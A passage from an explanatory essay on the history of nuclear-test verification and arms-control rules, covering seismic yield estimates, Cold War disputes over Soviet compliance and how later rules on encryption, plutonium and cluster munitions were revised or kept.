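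The Reagan administration preferred to measure yields with a cable buried near the explosion. It predicted an uncertainty factor of only 1.3, but in public it often failed to mention that this applied only to explosions in a kind of rock that Americans had already tested. In the joint experiment of 1988, this method put an American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have broken the treaty. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismologists had measured 140 kilotons, and American officials also insisted that the test was below the limit.

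Lost caveats cannot explain the 40-bit rule, because the National Research Council found no specific analysis behind it. They also do not explain why government experts so often reached the conclusions their governments wanted. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes how the 1959 technical talks divided almost entirely along national lines. American and Soviet scientists fitted different formulas to the same Nevada explosions. For a one-kiloton test, the American formula gave a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one gave 4.2. The Americans concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year would be at least as large as such a test, while the Soviet delegation's final figure was 3,000.

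The formula seismologists later adopted for Nevada gives 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two. The Soviet figure was closer to what they later found at the main Soviet test site, but nobody had data from there in 1959.

Political interest does not explain everything either. Hans Bethe supported a test ban but argued that cavities could hide explosions, because he thought the physics was right. American agencies also disagreed about the Soviet tests. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, recalls that the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not believe a violation was likely, while the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defense secretary's office did. President Reagan broke the tie in 1987 by repeating the charge that a violation was likely. Hafemeister was then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing and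 thinks the process was politicised, so this is one side's account, but later evidence on the yields supports that side.

Ordinary caution can also cause errors. In 1977 an Air Force panel agreed unanimously that the magnitudes of Soviet tests needed a correction for geology. It recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it did not want to underestimate a Soviet test. This made the United States less likely to miss a violation but more likely to report one that had not happened.

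### What became of the rules

What happened to a rule depended more on who wanted it changed and how much equipment already relied on it than on how badly the claim behind it had failed.

Two sets of rules use criteria that inspectors can apply without relying on the disputed technical claims. The IAEA applies the same threshold to reactor-grade and weapon-grade plutonium, so nobody has to decide how much plutonium-240 would spoil a bomb. The treaty on cluster munitions limits the number and weight of submunitions instead of setting a failure rate. These rules require states to accept more inspections or give up more weapons, and several major military powers refused to join the cluster munitions treaty.

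Officials revised the limits on encryption and genetic engineering when the people subject to them pressed for looser rules. Software companies wanted to sell abroad, and biologists wanted to do experiments. NIH also gained a procedure for regularly revising its rules, which let it keep relaxing them as evidence accumulated. Clipper had almost no users to defend it or demand that it be fixed, so the government let it lapse.

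Rules that had become too loose were harder to tighten. No industry stood to gain from restoring the limit on quantities of uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, and companies now design reactors that depend on having no such limit. Weak ciphers survived in browsers because engineers kept old options for compatibility. Website operators removed most of the FREAK risk within a week of learning about it, but police forces and railways cannot replace thousands of radios so quickly. Seals also changed slowly. The IAEA had used its metal seal in various forms for more than 50 years, according to *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021).

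Excessive doubt about detecting underground tests led to their exemption from the 1963 treaty. This did lasting damage because the exemption soon had powerful defenders. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support for the treaty conditional on an extensive programme of underground testing. They also asked for better monitoring, which helped seismologists correct the original error, but by then the weapons laboratories had a large testing programme to protect.

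Doubt that anyone could measure Soviet yields also delayed the evidence that could have resolved it. Under the 1974 threshold treaty, each side was to give the other the yields of two explosions from each geologically distinct test area, but only after ratification, and the doubt made senators hesitate to ratify. The exchange took place in June 1988, more than 12 years after the limit took effect. In 1979 the United States proposed placing an American seismic station in the Soviet city of Obninsk. The Soviet Union accepted a few months later, but after the invasion of Afghanistan the United States decided that its own export controls prevented it from supplying the equipment.

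Van der Vink and Paine argue that the real obstacle to stricter limits was that several American administrations wanted to keep testing. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which campaigned for a test ban, but an account by a former Reagan defence official supports their argument. The official wrote in 1988 that some colleagues saw a benefit in long discussions of the cable method, because it was useless for finding secret tests and time spent on it would postpone pressure for a full ban. Krass, in the study for SIPRI, described a similar dispute over a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Reagan administration called the ban unverifiable, although other analysts made a strong case that inspectors could check it. Krass also thought that most proposals raised genuine verification problems, so such an objection is not by itself a sign of bad faith.

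Doubts about detecting nuclear tests outlasted the Cold War. In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty after hurried hearings and three days of debate. Corden writes that the senators' concerns included verification, undetected cheating, and whether the United States could maintain its weapons without testing them.
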